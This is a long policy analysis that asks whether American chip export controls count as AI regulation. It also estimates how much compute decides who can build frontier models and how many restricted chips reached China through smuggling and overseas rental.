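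These provisions concern who may have a model and what it is for. None of them requires a developer to find out whether the model is safe. One reply is that regulation doesn't need to set a standard of quality. A law against selling fireworks to children is still a law about fireworks, even though it doesn't require the factory to make them burn evenly. That reply is right about the meaning of "regulation". But chip controls don't specify what a developer has to do before releasing a model, so a survey for readers who want to know that has a good reason to leave them out.

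### If chips count, so do electricity, visas and subsidies

Large AI models need electricity, researchers and chip factories as well as chips. If limiting chip exports is AI regulation because AI needs chips, then laws on power stations, immigration and factory grants seem to qualify too, which would make the term very broad.

Alondra Nelson, who was acting director of the White House science office under President Biden, argued in the journal *Science* in January 2026 that the deregulation of AI is a mirage. Nelson explained the argument a week later at an event recorded in Data & Society's *One Year Later* (2026). The Trump administration had cut back the agencies that used to police AI, such as those that deal with consumer fraud and job discrimination. But in Nelson's view it was steering AI through other channels, and more aggressively than any recent administration had steered any policy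 area. Those channels include export controls on chips, a government stake in the chipmaker Intel, visa limits, decisions about research funding, and attempts to override state laws. Nelson calls this a "rearrangement" of AI regulation.

Others treat hardware and money as part of the same subject. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that American policy now goes beyond deregulation to include direct investment and subsidies. Sitaraman, in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, treats chips as the first of four layers of AI and proposes competition policies for each layer, such as preventing public money for chip factories from entrenching dominant companies and requiring owners of essential infrastructure to serve small customers on equal terms.

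None of this quite shows that all these measures are regulation. Nelson says "we don't usually call" the new tools regulation and that none looks like regulation "in the textbook sense", but elsewhere in the same conversation says AI is being regulated through them. The argument is convincing that these measures are governance, meaning ways a government steers a technology, but less convincing that they are regulation. Curl and Rozenshtein distinguish the two by treating regulation as one tool among several, alongside technical standards, government purchasing and defensive technology. On that view, a subsidy can be AI policy without being AI regulation.

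Anyone who wants to count chip controls as AI regulation, but not other chip policies, needs a rule for separating them. Schuett's definition provides one, since it requires a measure to be binding and have an AI-specific aim. The CHIPS Act, which Congress passed in August 2022, is a good first test. It set aside $39 billion in grants for chip factories in the United States, plus a tax credit. Companies don't have to apply, but those that take a grant must agree not to expand their advanced chipmaking in China or other countries of concern for ten years, and the government can demand the money back if they do. That condition has a similar aim to an export control and binds the companies that accept it, but the Act as a whole isn't specific to AI. Its grants also support chips for phones, cars and weapons, and Congress reserved $2 billion for older kinds of chip. In August 2025, the Trump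 administration turned part of Intel's unpaid grants into a stake of about 10%, which gave the government influence over the company but didn't create any rule for AI.

The EU Chips Act, in force since September 2023, also isn't AI regulation in Schuett's sense, because its aim is to keep sectors such as health care, energy and transport supplied with chips. Much of the Act concerns investment, but parts of it are binding regulation. In a serious shortage, the European Commission can require chip companies to hand over information, and can order certain factories that have received special status under the Act to fill priority orders first. Counting the BIS limits on AI chips as AI regulation therefore doesn't commit anyone to counting every law on semiconductors.

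Visa rules also fall outside AI regulation, at least as the United States has written them so far. Proclamation 10043, which President Trump signed in May 2020, barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to China's "military-civil fusion" policy from entering on student or exchange visas. It binds consular officers and applicants, and its reasoning is close to that of the chip controls. But it covers research in many fields, so it can apply to a materials scientist as easily as to someone who trains language models. Anyone who counts chip controls as AI regulation should probably also count a rule that refused visas specifically to people who build large AI models.

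Electricity is the hardest case. A 2025 Texas law, SB 6, requires new electricity users that draw 75 megawatts or more, enough to power nearly 60,000 H100s, to be able to cut their consumption in a grid emergency. Data centres were the main reason for the law, but it aims to prevent blackouts and would treat a steelworks or bitcoin mine of the same size no differently. On Schuett's definition it is energy regulation, but the White House order mentions data-centre infrastructure and so might count it as a state AI law.

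| Measure | Binding | AI-specific aim |
|---|---|---|
| BIS limits on AI chips | Yes | Mostly, and most clearly in the November 2026 rule |
| BIS limits on lithography machines | Yes | Partly |
| US CHIPS Act | Only on companies that take the money | No |
| EU Chips Act | Partly, chiefly in a shortage | No |
| Proclamation 10043 on visas | Yes | No |
| Texas SB 6 on electricity | Yes | No |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Yes |

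The slippery-slope argument is weaker than it first seemed. Lithography machines are the difficult case in the table. A strict reader could count BIS's limits on AI chips and high-bandwidth memory as AI regulation and its limits on lithography machines as industrial or security policy, even though BIS sometimes changes both in a single rule.

This stopping point depends on a rule's stated purpose, which the H20 case showed to be unreliable. Someone who distrusts official reasons can instead ask whether most of the restricted item is used for AI, which is true of AI chips but not of electricity.

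### Few governments can use chip controls

A survey that compares countries should ask questions on which any of them could score well. Only the United States can restrict Nvidia's sales by sending the company a letter, and Brazil and Kenya have no comparable company to restrict. Giving points for chip controls would reward a country for its industry rather than for its laws.

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) compares policy in eight jurisdictions as of 15 August 2026. It keeps facts about computing power and the size of the economy in separate tables, so that no government scores higher "merely because it has more compute". This is sensible, but it doesn't justify leaving out export controls, because a law about who may buy computing power is a policy, not a measure of how much a country has.

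More governments can act on chips than this claim suggests. The Netherlands and Japan license exports of chipmaking machines. Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers in June 2025. A month later Malaysia, which designs no leading AI chips, began requiring permits to export American AI chips or ship them through the country. A government needs chips passing through its ports to do this, and many governments have them. Flatley notes that Canada, the EU, the UK and Australia also limit exports of their most advanced technology, and suggests that the American AI Diffusion Rule might push others to copy it. The rule never had that effect because BIS did not enforce it, but the Malaysian permit shows that chip rules can spread, partly under American pressure.

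The same objection applies to some model rules. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, and very few places have any such company. California could regulate these developers effectively because they were already there. Nobody concludes from this that SB 53 isn't AI regulation.

A careful survey can handle countries' unequal capacity to control chips by giving chip controls a separate column, or by scoring only countries that have something to control. The point about comparison is therefore a good one about scoring, but it has no bearing on what kind of law a chip control is.

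### Separate study without exclusion

A person can think chip controls are best analysed separately and still count them as AI regulation. Tax scholars often study inheritance tax apart from sales tax without denying that both are taxes.

Several writers on AI already work this way. Belfield covers domestic regulation of frontier AI and the agreement on chips in separate sections, gives them separate institutions and tools, and presents the chip agreement as an international extension of the domestic rules. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) names Executive Order 14110 and the chip controls as two main elements of the Biden administration's regulation of frontier AI, and describes each in its own terms. It calls the chip controls the "toothier part". Curl and Rozenshtein make chipmakers one of their seven stages, with its own list of strengths and weaknesses.

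There are good reasons to separate chip controls from rules on AI models, because they require different evidence and can weaken in different ways. Judging BIS's chip rules requires evidence about smuggling, factory output and foreign substitutes, while judging a model rule requires evidence about tests, accidents and whether companies tell the truth in their safety reports. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that chip controls can lose force through use, because every refused buyer has a reason to fund an alternative supplier or find an algorithm that needs fewer chips. Companies can also evade a duty to report accidents, but reporting one accident doesn't make the next one harder to regulate.

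Export controls on chips place duties on sellers, few governments can impose them, and they set no safety standard for models. These are reasons to study them separately. Excluding them from AI regulation also requires a definition under which AI regulation must govern AI systems themselves or must protect the public at large. People may define the term either way, but the first definition excludes the EU's rules on general-purpose models, and the second excludes laws written for national security even when they restrict models directly. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* needs neither definition, because it can leave compute out of its policy scores without taking a view on how to classify laws about compute.

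### What readers miss either way

Leaving chip controls out makes the American government look more passive than it is. Nelson worries that people who believe the government is deregulating will stop paying attention while officials make large decisions with no public notice, comment period or court review. This is partly true of chip controls. BIS publishes its general rules and usually invites comments, though often late. But the Export Control Reform Act exempts this work from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally gives the public the right to comment on federal rules and challenge them in court. Is-informed letters are even less open. The public learned of the one on the H20 from Nvidia's filing to investors.

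Alanoca and Lévesque also want governments to be more open about how and why they regulate AI. They find a hands-off stance on social harms hard to justify when the US government intervenes so readily on chips. A survey of AI regulation that omits the chip rules hides that inconsistency, because the government then appears not to intervene at all.

Counting chip controls as AI regulation also obscures what the regulation does. Curl and Rozenshtein count over 1,200 AI bills introduced by American state legislators in 2025 and almost 150 enacted, on subjects from deepfakes to biased decisions. They complain that the press calls all of it "AI legislation", which makes it hard to see which harm a law addresses. Including chip controls makes this worse. A reader who learns that the United States has some of the world's strictest AI regulation might suppose that it protects people in the United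 States from biased software or untested models, which the chip controls don't do.

A single total for "AI regulation" also hides whom the rules constrain. The chip controls mostly constrain companies and researchers in other countries, while SB 53 constrains a handful of large developers, most of them in California.

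## How far access to chips decides who can build advanced AI

Export controls on chips, even if perfectly enforced, would do little to decide who builds advanced AI unless developers need large numbers of chips to build the most capable models. The evidence from 2026 partly supports the premise that they do. A shortage of chips slows a developer's research and restricts how many people can use its models, but it does much less to stop a large company from training one model close to the best.

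### Why more compute gives better models

A language model's loss measures how far off its predictions of the next token are. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, then working with OpenAI, found with colleagues that loss falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows, as long as the model and the training text grow too. In their experiments, loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the loss by 11% (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89), and cutting it by another 11% takes another tenfold increase.

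Small reductions in loss have accompanied large improvements in what models can do. Developers could also use the scaling curve to estimate what they would get for their money before spending it, which is one reason they kept buying chips.

But each curve describes one training method, and a better method gives a lower curve. Epoch AI defines software progress in AI as reducing the training compute needed to reach a given capability, through better algorithms or data. Most people call this algorithmic progress.

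A mixture-of-experts design reduces the computation needed for training by passing each token through only a few parts of the model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in October 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights but uses only about 104 billion of them for any one token, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026). At six operations per weight, training takes about 6 × 10¹¹ operations per token, compared with 1.7 × 10¹³, or 27 times as many, if the model used every weight. The true saving is smaller, because a model that used all its weights for every token would also perform better.

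### What a sixfold yearly gain does to a fixed number of chips

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Models released several years apart are hard to compare because new models soon get nearly full marks on old tests. Ho and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that puts each AI model's ability and each test's difficulty on a single scale, which let them estimate how much less compute later models needed to reach a given level.

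Suppose a leading model took 10²⁶ operations to train in December 2025. A year later, a developer could match it with a sixth as many, or about 1.7 × 10²⁵. If the requirement falls sixfold again the following year, 2.8 × 10²⁴ will be enough. The table shows how long these runs would take at 40% efficiency on 10,000 H100s and on 758, which is roughly the number at which the data-centre rule of November 2026 starts to require a licence.

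| Training starts | Operations needed | On 10,000 H100s | On 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 10²⁶ | 10 months | 10.6 years |
| December 2026 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 7 weeks | 21 months |
| December 2027 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 8 days | 3.5 months |

At this rate, any fixed BIS limit on computing power becomes six times looser every year. BIS would have to lower the threshold to about 126 H100s by the end of 2027 to keep models trained on rented chips from becoming more capable.

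The sixfold rate is uncertain. Earlier estimates were nearer threefold, which would leave last year's model needing 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations today. The estimate also depends on the starting models, since a model trained inefficiently is easy to match with less compute. Later developers can also train on text written by a leading model, but only because someone else has already trained that model. The sixfold figure is therefore probably a better guide to the compute needed to catch up than to the compute needed to be first.

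### Anthropic's figures for 2026

Kaplan and McCandlish later co-founded Anthropic, and in December 2026 they announced that training compute had become a poor guide to capability. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had typically overestimated how much compute the models' training used.

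Anthropic had expected otherwise. In early 2025 the company told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. It added that future models would be much bigger (Mollick, quoted in Willison 2025).

The new figure covers all of training. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that McCandlish confirmed it includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and the developer's software rewards good results. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov points out that the figure applies only to "most" models, so Anthropic's largest, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. Anthropic may also train more efficiently than its rivals. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that the company believes it does, though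 it can't see their data.

Reinforcement learning is a large part of why the size of the first training stage, pretraining, is a less reliable guide to a model's capability than it used to be. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 机器之心, reports the figures that Kaplan published. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a pretraining loss of 0.279, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than its o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored 137 to o3's 149.

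More recently, the mismatch has reversed. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Progress in general capability has sped up far less.

Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers use it to run experiments, generate training text and do reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ operations, even if it put no limit on the speed of its research.

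Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's bill for computing power and infrastructure came to just under $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million for the whole of 2023. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million H100-hours, which would cost $140 million at a rental price of $2 an hour, or 1.4% of the quarter's spending. Even if Anthropic trained several such models in the quarter, it spent nearly all the money on other things.

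### American and Chinese chips, American and Chinese models

Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, five American companies held over 14 million H100-equivalents and Chinese companies held about 1 million, not counting rented or smuggled chips.

If Chinese developers had equally good algorithms but a fourteenth of the compute for each training run, then at a sixfold yearly gain they would match an American model about 1.5 years after its release (log 14 ÷ log 6).

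The measured gap is much shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between the release of a model's weights and the first day a public proprietary model had scored as well. The scores come from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. It had been available through Moonshot's service since 23 October, when it was 52 days behind. By 3 December no open-weight model had overtaken Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the gap had grown to 93 days.

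Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, on an index that combines many tests. The leading open-weight model is Chinese, so the figure is a reasonable stand-in for the gap between China and the United States. The match is inexact because some open-weight models are American and some Chinese models are closed.

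These numbers may understate how far behind the followers are, because developers can tune a model for public tests or accidentally train on the answers. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found open models 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones but 8 to 10 months behind on those with private questions. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results vary in the same way. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted that the model ranked behind only Claude Opus 5.5 on one Artificial Analysis index when it came out. But it came 13th on Agent Arena, which evaluates models using over 17,500 sessions of real users' long tasks.

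American companies also hold back stronger models. In September 2026, Anthropic had a model that scored higher on its capability index than Fable 5.2, which it released in November. By November, it had an even stronger one. The Chinese lag is probably some months longer than Raschka's figure when measured against the leading companies' internal models, unless Chinese companies are holding back as much.

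Even a lag of eight to ten months would be well short of the year and a half predicted from the chip ratio. Several things probably explain the difference. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about a month on 100,000 H100s, so a country with a million H100-equivalents can do one if a single company can get a tenth of them. Much of the American total is used to serve customers or run software unrelated to training the best models. Chinese developers also rent chips abroad and learn from what American companies publish or sell.

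Amazon's experience shows that having many chips isn't enough to reach the frontier either. Its Ergo model was 175 days behind the frontier by Raschka's measure when the company published the weights on 1 December 2026. Moonshot, with far fewer chips, was about three months ahead of Ergo. Amazon may not have put all the resources it could into Ergo, but as one of the five largest owners of AI chips, it had the hardware to do better.

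The argument that China could do without American chips became popular in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run for the model R1 was built on used 2,048 H800s, a chip Nvidia had sold to China legally under the first American rule, and cost about $5.6 million at rental prices. That figure left out earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek itself said, but many commentators took it as the price of a frontier model. R1 was 130 days behind at launch on Raschka's measure, twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. It is now one of a series of Chinese models that have stayed a few months behind.

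### Whether efficiency favours the developer with more chips

Defenders of chip controls reply that better algorithms help everyone. If an American developer trains with 10²⁷ operations and a Chinese one with 10²⁶, and both learn a method six times as efficient, the American still has ten times as much effective compute.

Some methods widen the gap between developers with many chips and those with few. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements do little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In an example with made-up numbers, a mixture of experts cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. A university with a few chips would get almost nothing from it. But Moonshot and DeepSeek already train at a scale where such methods help, so this effect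 shuts out small developers more than it holds back large Chinese ones.

The reply is right about relative position. But with a sixfold yearly gain, the Chinese developer in the example reaches the American's starting level in about 15 months (log 10 ÷ log 6 years) without buying more chips. With a threefold yearly gain, it takes 25 months. A tenfold advantage in chips therefore delays a rival by one to two years, as long as the advantage lasts. That delay is valuable to a government that wants to stay ahead, but it doesn't permanently keep a particular ability from a rival.

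Who can build advanced AI also depends on who learns new methods. Companies treat their best algorithms as trade secrets, which export controls on chips do not protect. When the independent evaluator METR studied Anthropic's research in autumn 2026, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If such findings can speed up competitors, access to chips is not their only constraint.

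### Running experiments

Developers improve algorithms mostly by trying ideas, which takes chips. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the speed of software progress as proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45, where labour includes work by AI systems.

Under this formula, a laboratory with the same labour as its rival but a tenth of the research compute progresses at 35% of the rival's speed (10^−0.45). If the rival's efficiency improves sixfold in a year, the laboratory's improves about 1.9-fold. To keep up, the laboratory would need 6.6 times as much labour, and because AI does a growing share of that labour, adding labour increasingly requires chips too. The exponents are assumptions, though Tadepalli says the main conclusion doesn't depend on the exact equation.

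METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that when a company's researchers become more productive, it has good reason to buy them more compute, because they have more ideas to test. AI's share falls below half once that is taken into account. Tadepalli sees this as support for rules that restrict research compute.

If the formula is even roughly right, Chinese laboratories should be falling further behind each year in the discoveries they make themselves. They aren't falling further behind overall, which suggests that a good part of their progress comes from methods other people found. A laboratory that relies on other people's methods can follow closely but will find it hard to take the lead.

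More compute after pretraining can also help directly. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot built the model on the same base as its predecessor, K3, and gave it substantially more reinforcement learning. K3 was 95 days behind at release, while K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. Moonshot also changed part of the architecture, so the extra compute may not explain all of the improvement.

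### Serving users

The computing needed to run a model grows with demand. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 208 billion operations for each token it reads or writes. Suppose 100 million people each use 10,000 tokens a day, which is a few long conversations. Serving them would take about 6,000 H100s at 40% efficiency, a level that good training jobs achieve but few services reach. If each person instead had an agent that read and wrote a million tokens a day, the service would need about 600,000 H100s, more than half of what all Chinese companies held at the end of 2025. Every 12 hours, it would perform as many operations as a 10²⁵-operation training run. Providers can reduce the computing needed somewhat by storing and reusing text the model has already processed.

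A country can have enough chips to train a model near the frontier but far too few to deploy it across its economy. The quantity of chips matters a great deal for serving the model, but they don't have to be the best ones, since the H20 does the job well.

AI companies have to divide their chips between serving customers and doing research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes slowing AI down by changing that division, without taking any chips away. Its illustrative company, which isn't based on real data, starts with 64% of its compute on research into more capable models and 19% on serving customers. Under the proposal, the company would move most of the research share to other uses. The paper estimates that capping such research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year.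 A Chinese company with a popular product and a fixed supply of chips faces a similar trade-off without anyone imposing it, because the chips it uses to serve customers aren't available for experiments.

Moonshot can avoid part of the trade-off by publishing the weights and letting others run the model. Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up 5.6 terabytes at full precision and about 1.4 in compressed form, as 问舟 notes, which is too much for a home computer. But 18 H100s have enough memory to hold the compressed version, and a company in Germany or the United States can buy those and run the model without Moonshot supplying any chips.

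## How well the controls keep chips from China

By the end of 2025, smugglers had probably moved several hundred thousand restricted chips into China, and Chinese companies were renting even more computing power abroad, mostly legally. American export controls still made chips scarcer and more expensive in China.

### Estimates of smuggled chips

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers extrapolate from known cases. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, though the number could be from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In its median estimate, smuggled chips made up 10% of the training capacity that China acquired that year.

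*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 article in the ChinaTalk newsletter, started from the CNAS figure, added a simulation of 2025, and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of that year.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 chips diverted to China, about 3% of the world's AI computing power. It combines two methods. The first lists every case that prosecutors or journalists alleged, discounts the list for false or exaggerated claims, and scales it up for cases nobody found, which gives about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one probably sold in a year, which gives about 700,000.

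The weakest number in the first method is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI used a median of 25%, partly because investigators detect about that share of tax evasion, with a range of 10% to 80%. The estimate changes eightfold across that range. The three estimates also aren't independent. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both built on the CNAS model, and all three rely on mostly the same press reports, so their rough agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

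SemiAnalysis, a commercial research firm that tracks the chip supply chain, gives a higher figure. Its *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power in total.

The servers in a criminal case involving the manufacturer Super Micro give a way to estimate how many chips 1.5 gigawatts could run. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that those servers would need over 100 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that they contain about 80,000 chips, which means roughly 1.25 kilowatts a chip. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts would run 1.2 million chips. That would be 1.2 million H100-equivalents if all the chips were H100s, or about 2.1 million if half were the faster B200s, as Epoch AI assumes for the Super Micro servers.

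| Estimate | Period | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Nanos and colleagues | Published December 2026 | 1.2 to 2.1 million (converted from 1.5 gigawatts) | "More than" 1.5 gigawatts |

Much of the difference may come from the dates the estimates cover. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspect trade in public statistics for 2026 alone. At the prices in the Super Micro case, that would buy about 350,000 chips, or 620,000 H100-equivalents assuming the same mix of models. Adding the 620,000 to Epoch AI's median gives about 1.3 million, within the converted range.

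The public part of the SemiAnalysis evidence is weaker than the firm suggests. China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China. But China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them, so legal sales of ordinary servers through Malaysia also widen the gap. The prices are stronger evidence, because servers in the Malaysian and Indonesian trade average $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server costs. Nanos and colleagues call these public sources "infallible", but an average price can't show whether a particular shipment had a licence.

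*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an Epoch AI analysis by Juniewicz, compares the two countries' records of a single trade route. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would produce such a gap, because an exporter breaking American rules has a reason to hide the sale, while selling the chips inside China is legal. At Super Micro prices, the missing $3.2 billion would be about 100,000 chips.

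### Prosecutions and missing chips

The Super Micro case is the largest prosecution so far. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a co-founder with smuggling AI servers to China. They allege that several employees sent $2.5 billion of servers to a front company and that most went on to China. The indictment specifies $510 million worth that arrived in April and May 2025. Grunewald reports that a Bangkok firm received the servers, and notes that Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts of data-centre capacity.

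In Singapore, prosecutors accuse the chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in the region, of running a smuggling operation. Epoch AI counts about 10,000 chips in that case. The charge is fraud, for allegedly misleading the server suppliers, because Singapore does not enforce American export rules. The chief executive has pleaded not guilty. The cases that have produced guilty pleas are much smaller. One plea deal, involving the company Hao Global, covers 1,776 H100s that apparently reached China.

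Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the center of the 2026 dispute in Washington, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and could not find about 50,000 of them. After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling any. The Justice Department has taken over the investigation.

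Epoch AI's list of alleged smuggling cases totals about 280,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 90% of them from the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases. If Nvidia did find all of Megaspeed's chips outside China, the total falls by about 40%. The list is therefore a poor guide to the exact number of chips smuggled, though the grey-market evidence doesn't depend on either case.

All these estimates leave out a different kind of leak. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), Huawei violated American controls by using shell companies to obtain over two million advanced dies, the pieces of silicon that go into finished chips. TSMC made the dies, and in 2025 American officials were considering fining it $1 billion.

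ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese buyers have acquired about 600,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of its 910Cs. Together these required about 1.9 million dies, because each 910C contains two. SMIC made some of the dies, but TSMC could have made a large share. ChinaTalk counts the chips as Chinese production. They amount to 700,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggled chips.

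### Jensen Huang before the Senate

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of anyone diverting AI chips to China. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling.

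*Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Senator Elizabeth Warren accusing Huang of lying repeatedly to justify chip sales to China. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, also asked whether companies like Nvidia could be trusted without constant oversight. The hearing followed a scandal over Huang's undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang had resigned in November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him on the 23rd.

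Huang's admission matters because Nvidia had a commercial interest in denying the problem, but it doesn't show how large the problem is. His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), is more guarded. In it, he says he believes Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer "it believed was diverting or would divert chips to China", and that he did not believe Megaspeed was doing so. Under American export law, however, a seller can have "knowledge" of a diversion if it was aware that one was highly probable, and a court can infer that awareness from a deliberate failure to look. Nvidia could therefore have broken the law even if Huang's statement is true.

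Huang also told the senators that no company could stop smuggling on its own. Nvidia has created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its board has set up a committee on export controls.

### Chips that Chinese companies used abroad

Renting probably gave Chinese companies more computing power than smuggling did. ChinaTalk estimates that they could use about 1.03 million H100-equivalents in foreign data centres (range 600,000 to 1.8 million), over a third of its 2.8 million estimate for China's total. The largest single source is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle developed with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Tencent and Alibaba also have projects in South-East Asia.

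This estimate is even less certain than those for smuggling, because cloud companies don't publish what share of their capacity serves Chinese customers. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American ones, and none would say.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers could use chips in overseas data centres for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data to and from China. The delay seems unlikely to be a serious obstacle, since during training the chips mainly exchange results with one another inside the data centre. The developer only needs to send instructions and receive the finished weights. China's own restrictions on sending user data abroad may matter more.

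The American lead of about 14 to 1 at the end of 2025 excludes smuggled and rented chips. Adding Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 and ChinaTalk's figure of 1.03 million to the Chinese side reduces the ratio to about five to one. With algorithms improving sixfold a year, the expected Chinese lag then falls from 18 months to about 11, which is much closer to the measured gap.

### After the November 2026 rule

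The data-centre rule of November 2026, which also covers chip shipments to five countries, affected server shipments within two weeks. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). Dell and Super Micro then told customers there that they couldn't deliver existing orders. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* describes the suspension as temporary.

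Data centres that had counted on Chinese tenants began looking for others. Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*, reports that the cost of renting Nvidia's B300, a recent Blackwell chip, had fallen. Nanos and colleagues add that some operators were reportedly trying to sell their chips and that banks had paused loans for related projects. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, had described Chinese firms as the dominant customers in South-East Asia's rental market, so one would expect prices to fall if many of them left.

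Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives, according to four people cited in AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). All of this evidence is early. Existing data centres have until February 2027 to get a licence, and shipments may have paused partly because companies are still working out what the rule requires.

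### What BIS has for enforcement

BIS has a small budget and staff for this job. Congress gave it $191 million a year for fiscal years 2023 to 2025 and about $235 million for 2026. It has fewer than 600 employees, who write the rules and handle licence applications for all kinds of goods as well as enforcing the controls. Megaspeed's purchases alone came to $4.6 billion, 24 times the bureau's 2025 budget.

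In mid-2025 BIS had about a dozen export control officers posted abroad, and one of them covered all of South-East Asia and Australia. These officers check whether goods are where the buyer said they would be, but they need the host government's cooperation. In mainland China, they can visit a site only if the Commerce Ministry agrees.

BIS relies heavily on sellers to check their own customers. Nvidia, for example, audited Megaspeed, a customer it had earned money from. A seller knows its products better than any inspector does, but it also has a financial reason to accept a customer's explanation.

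Enforcement has increased since 2025. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Tavenner (2026) notes that chips were still reaching China, which is one reason lawmakers want ways to verify a chip's location.

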